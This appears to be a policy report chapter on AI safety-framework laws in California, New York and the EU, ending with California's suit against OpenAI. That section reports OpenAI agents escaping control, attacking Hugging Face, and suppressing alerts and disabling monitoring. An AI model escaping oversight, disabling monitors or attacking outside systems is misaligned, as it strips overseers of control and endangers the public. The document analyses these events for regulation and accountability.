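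*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reported three benefits of the restaurant hygiene grade cards. Inspection scores rose by about 5%. Restaurants with an A began to earn about 5% more than those with a B, whereas hygiene scores had previously made no difference to revenue. Hospitalizations for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

The fall in illness was the most important result because neither inspectors nor restaurants controlled that measure. Inspectors could have raised scores just by grading more generously. The researchers compared the change in Los Angeles with the change in the rest of California, where the rule did not apply, and with changes in other digestive illnesses, which clean kitchens should not affect.

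Nearly 30 places, from New York to South Korea, have adopted restaurant grades since the study came out. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates it identified. Yet nobody had re-examined the study's result for almost 15 years.

Ho and colleagues reproduced the original result from the same five years of data, then added hospital records going back to 1983. The longer record showed that Southern California had suffered one of the state's largest salmonella outbreaks before the cards arrived. Hospital cases in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994, and they also fell sharply in neighbouring counties around 1998. The rest of California had not had such a severe outbreak, so comparing Los Angeles with the whole state made its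 recovery look like an effect of the cards.

As a placebo test, the researchers then pretended that the neighbouring counties had introduced grades in 1998. The original method produced nearly the same "effect" there, which suggests that it was detecting the end of the outbreak.

Ho and colleagues also found that the statistical model did not let food-borne illness and other digestive illness follow separate trends outside Los Angeles. In one comparison, which included a common infection that the original study had left out, the estimated effect of compulsory cards was a fall of about 26%. Correcting this fault reduced the estimate to about 10%, with so much uncertainty that the true effect could have been zero.

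In a published reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion that cases fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They acknowledged that the difference was not statistically significant when they compared the county only with the rest of Southern California. They wrote that this could be because the cards also improved hygiene in neighbouring counties.

That could have happened if, for example, restaurant chains raised standards everywhere, but it can't explain why cases began to fall four years before the cards existed. Ho and colleagues have the stronger argument about illness, and the evidence that the cards prevented it does not hold up. They did not show that the cards failed, though, and they acknowledge that their improved methods might miss even a substantial effect because a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital cases. They did not challenge the findings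 on inspection scores and revenue, so the evidence that the cards changed restaurants' scores and customers' choices still stands.

Safety frameworks lack some of the advantages that hygiene cards had. Inspectors graded every restaurant by the same standard, but each developer writes its own framework and mostly judges its own compliance. Diners who saw a C had a good reason to eat elsewhere because they themselves might get sick. A company that buys Tarn to answer customers' emails has much less reason to care whether Tarn could help someone make a pathogen, because the victims would probably be other people. The closest equivalent to a hygiene grade is a score like SaferAI's, which few buyers are likely to see.

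### How to test a disclosure duty

A better study would compare developers covered by a disclosure law with those not covered, both before and after the law takes effect. California's SB 53 makes one such study possible because it requires only large developers to publish a framework.

The study should not measure what companies publish, because the law makes them publish more. It should measure something that outsiders can test for themselves, such as the share of a fixed set of attacks that get past a model's safeguards. Suppose the results were as follows (the numbers are invented):

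| Developers | Successful attacks before the duty | Successful attacks after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the law | 40% | 20% | −20 points |
| Not covered | 50% | 38% | −12 points |

Safeguards improved in both groups, perhaps because everyone learned better methods. They improved by 20 points among the developers covered by the law and by 12 points among the others, so the law might have caused the 8-point difference. In a study of only the covered developers, the law's effect would have appeared to be 20 points.

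This subtraction works only if the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same pace. That is doubtful for AI, since the large developers have more money and more dangerous models. The researchers should therefore measure several earlier models from each company to check that the groups were improving at the same pace before the law. They could still do some of this now by attacking older models that the public can download or that companies still offer.

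A study of SB 53 should end its "before" period when lawmakers started to debate the law, because companies may prepare early. The law took effect in January 2026, so comparing December 2025 with February 2026 could miss most of its effect. The study will also underestimate the benefit if smaller developers copy the large ones' safeguards, much as Jin and Leslie suggested for the counties around Los Angeles.

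The leading developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily when California passed SB 53. For them, the law mainly made existing promises enforceable, so a study of its impact on these companies would estimate the effect of enforcement. To estimate the effect of publication itself, researchers would need companies that had no framework until a law required one. Laws that take effect on different dates in different places would help, because researchers could check whether safeguards improve each time a new group of companies has to publish.

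Comparing three covered developers with three others limits how sure anyone could be, because there are only 20 ways to choose three developers from six. Even if the covered group improved more than any other possible group of three, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. Testing many models from each company would make each company's figure more accurate, but the comparison would still include only six companies.

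Serious harm from AI models is too rare to serve as the main measure, although hospital cases served that purpose in Los Angeles. Researchers could instead combine the attack tests with other measures of conduct, such as how long a company takes to fix a fault that outsiders report. They should also run a placebo test before they publish, by pretending the law began a year earlier or covered the exempt companies. If the method still finds an improvement, it is measuring something other than the law's effect.

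## What the law requires, and how it is enforced

California, New York and the European Union now impose legal duties concerning documents that companies used to write voluntarily. The laws leave most of the content to the developer, which can face a penalty if it doesn't follow the safety framework it wrote.

Suppose Fellside's framework promises that an outside team will test Tarn's filter with 3,000 requests before release. Skipping the test would violate California's SB 53, even though the law doesn't mention filters or a number of requests. Without such a law, Fellside would risk little more than criticism, unless someone proved that the promise had deceived the public. But the threat of a fine also encourages vague wording, because a vaguer promise is harder to break.

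### Which developers and dangers SB 53 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

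A start-up with revenue of $40 million could therefore train a model as powerful as Tarn without publishing a framework. It would still have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but the clause that sets the fines names only large developers. Lawmakers wanted to spare smaller companies but acknowledged that those companies' models might one day need further legislation. From 2027, a state department has to recommend each year whether to update the definitions. They may need updating because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power.

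The law is concerned with "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of these ways:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
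- the model escapes the control of its developer or user

The second item leaves a gap. If a criminal gang directs Tarn step by step through an attack on a hospital, a person is overseeing the model, so the attack appears to fall outside the definition no matter how many patients die. Many companies' frameworks do cover this kind of help to hackers. A framework can therefore cover more than the law requires, and a large developer has to keep any extra promises it includes.

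### What developers must disclose

| Disclosure | Who must make it | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Review at least once a year; publish important changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | The public | By the day of release |
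| Summary of catastrophic risks from using models inside the company | Large developers | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
| Critical safety incident | All frontier developers | The same office, in confidence | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |

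The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, incident response, and the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. The law does not set a minimum standard for any of them, so Fellside may set its thresholds as high as it likes.

A system card can serve as the transparency report, in which a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers of METR's Frontier Risk Report had no such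 guarantee. The rule does not limit what a company can cut from an outside evaluator's report, because it covers only what developers publish to comply with the law.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. This exception would probably make it hard to bring a case over wording like Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", which was literally true of the company's central estimate.

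Lawmakers added the good-faith exception as the bill moved through the legislature. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential. Anthropic supported the bill.

The same amendments removed contractors from the bill's protection for whistleblowers. Under the final law, a developer may not punish an employee who works on critical safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general, or use a contract to prevent such a report. A Fellside engineer who discovered that the monitoring had stopped for a week would be protected if she reported this to the attorney general and reasonably believed that it created such a danger. An embedded evaluator who discovered the same thing would probably have no protection under these rules, because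 he works for someone else.

### Outside evaluation is left to the developer

SB 53 does not require outside testing of models. A large developer must describe in its framework its approach to using third parties, and state in each transparency report the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. It could lawfully report that they were not involved, unless it had promised otherwise in its framework.

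According to another California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required outside audits, but not until 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require outside audits.

The law's definition of "deploy" helps outside evaluators, because it excludes giving them a model mainly so that they can evaluate it. Fellside could therefore let a team evaluate a model in its offices months before release without first having to publish a transparency report.

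### Serious incidents that may not have to be reported

A developer has to report only four kinds of incident. The first is theft, alteration or other unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or injury. The second is loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

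In the best-known AI safety incident of the year, OpenAI's agents spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, but nobody is known to have died or been injured. The attack might fit the last description if the agents deceived OpenAI to escape its controls. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the agents exploited weak controls without deceiving anyone, or that the attack did not demonstrate a higher risk of mass death or of $1 billion in damage. So it is uncertain whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack.

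Less famous incidents are even less likely to qualify. California alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (International Business Times UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). The law required OpenAI to report one of these incidents only if it hurt somebody or involved a kind of deception the law covers. Lawmakers deliberately limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. This spares companies from reporting every odd test result, but the state may not hear about a dangerous pattern until someone is injured.

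### How large the fines are

A large developer can be fined for failing to publish a required document, making a forbidden statement, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own framework. The fine can be up to $1 million for each violation, depending on how serious it is. Only the attorney general can bring a case.

For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The total could be much higher if a court finds many violations. If Fellside released Tarn without its promised filter and took 30 days to install it, a court might treat that as one violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million, or as 30 violations, with a maximum of $30 million. The text is unclear on this point. A delay in release could easily cost a leading developer more than $1 million, so a single fine would not deter a company that was willing to accept the bad publicity.

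### New York, the European Union and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a framework and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

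The European system is stricter in several respects. Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". That threshold is a tenth of California's, so the Act can cover smaller models. Companies can show that they comply by signing the code of practice and following its Safety and Security chapter. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show how.

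A company that follows the chapter sends its framework to the European AI Office, along with a report on each covered model. It publishes summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. European regulators can therefore see more than Californian ones, while the public may see less. The chapter also requires companies to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to doing their own tests. It has two exceptions:

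- The company can show that the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.
- The company looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint one. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions have a reasonable purpose. A minor update to Tarn shouldn't need a new outside evaluation, and Fellside can't hire qualified experts if there are none. But the company first judges whether two models are similarly safe, and it may get that wrong if the newer model has an ability nobody has tested for. The second exception could apply often, because only a few dozen organisations do this work. A company could also fail to find an evaluator because it offered too little time or demanded too much control over the report. The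 AI Office should ask for the terms that evaluators refused before it accepts that none was available.

When a company appoints an evaluator, it chooses which one, and the code doesn't define "appropriate" access, which prompted Charnock and colleagues to propose their levels. Under Article 92 of the Act, however, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

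| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required | Yes, from large developers | Yes, from large developers | Yes, from companies that follow the code |
| Published or given to a regulator | Published | Published | Given to the AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
| Outside evaluation required | No | No | Yes under the code, with two exceptions |
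| Who picks the evaluator | The developer, if it uses one | The developer, if it uses one | The developer, but the Commission can appoint its own experts |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Four months is too short to judge how readily it will impose fines or appoint its own experts. The power to appoint experts may affect negotiations even if it is never used, since a company that refuses reasonable terms to its chosen evaluator could later face one appointed by the Commission.

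Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the other two states' laws on outside checks by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. California's abandoned requirement would have started two years later, so auditors will have less time to recruit and train staff. The value of the audits will also depend on whether auditors can judge the quality of a company's testing or only check that it followed its framework.

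### Attempts to settle who may audit

A duty to hire an auditor achieves little if anyone can claim to be one. Two California bills proposed different ways to address this. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some legal protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol in a new state register, where people could also report auditors' misconduct.

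Certification that carries legal protection would give developers a strong reason to submit to outside checks, without the state having to employ many inspectors. But developers would also have a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, as Gujarat's factories could with their pollution auditors. The attorney general could withdraw a lenient certifier's status, but would first have to find out that it was lenient.

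A register, which is a more modest step, would list who is offering audits for developers and regulators to see, and would record complaints. Enrolling would not prove that an auditor knows how to test a frontier model. California could combine the two ideas by randomly assigning auditors from the register to developers, at least for routine checks that several auditors can do.

The federal government has relied on a voluntary promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of each company's board. Nobody can enforce it in court, so it can't resolve a dispute over whether an auditor is independent enough, such as whether Accenture's other business with Anthropic should matter.

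A company can face legal consequences if it misleads the public about keeping its voluntary promises. California's case against OpenAI relies on this principle.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The first public dispute over SB 53 came in February 2026, when a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that the model was the first OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a model at that level. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The group could not sue OpenAI under SB 53, because only the attorney general can.

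The attorney general, Rob Bonta, began a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August. His office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws on its title page and makes no claim under SB 53 itself. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law covers conduct that endangers a community or a considerable number of people.

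In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta calls the company's safety promises deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state also argues that the testing endangered the public regardless of what OpenAI had promised.

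The state can make either argument without proving a breach of SB 53 or the Preparedness Framework. It could still use such a breach to support its case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices and SB 53 adds to a company's other legal duties without replacing them. But the general assurances are easier to use, because to show deception the state can compare the assurance of "constant oversight" with what happened in July. A breach of the framework would require proof that a particular clause applied to an experimental model and that OpenAI had not followed it.

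The older laws also offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. SB 53 provides only for fines, while the state now wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from misconduct. It is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would come to:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

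That is less than half the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53. The court might count many more violations, such as one for every person who read a misleading statement. If it doesn't, an order changing how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more than the penalty.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that, since the attack, the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions or goals. He said the company would continue to work constructively with the attorney general.

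Other developers having the same problem does not show that OpenAI's assurances were accurate. It matters more to the nuisance claim, because no law sets an industry standard for isolation and monitoring, so a judge would have to decide how much is enough. The two sides also disagree about OpenAI's cooperation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

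Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. Bonta cites the company's October report that agents used inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites a research report from a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers' lawyers might conclude that publishing less is safer. The state could answer that OpenAI's alleged offence was to promise oversight it didn't have, and that a company which describes its weaknesses accurately is harder to accuse of deception. A court could encourage such disclosures by reducing the penalty when a company makes them promptly.

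### Other states' demands

Other states have also relied mostly on general law. In October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). These cases concern harm to ChatGPT's users, including children and people who received dangerous medical advice, so they are weak evidence of whether states will enforce safety frameworks.

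A coalition of 15 states has demanded that OpenAI be more open about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The coalition considers the attack evidence that OpenAI failed to test its technology responsibly.

Florida is suing for something closer to compulsory outside evaluation. Its attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing AI models without "third-party guardrails", according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The lawsuit also accuses the company of spurring young people to commit crimes and violence, and asks the court to bar it from offering ChatGPT to minors. If Florida wins, a judge could impose an outside check on OpenAI before Illinois's audits begin. The judge would then have to decide who is qualified to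 do the checking, what they may see, and whether OpenAI can choose them.
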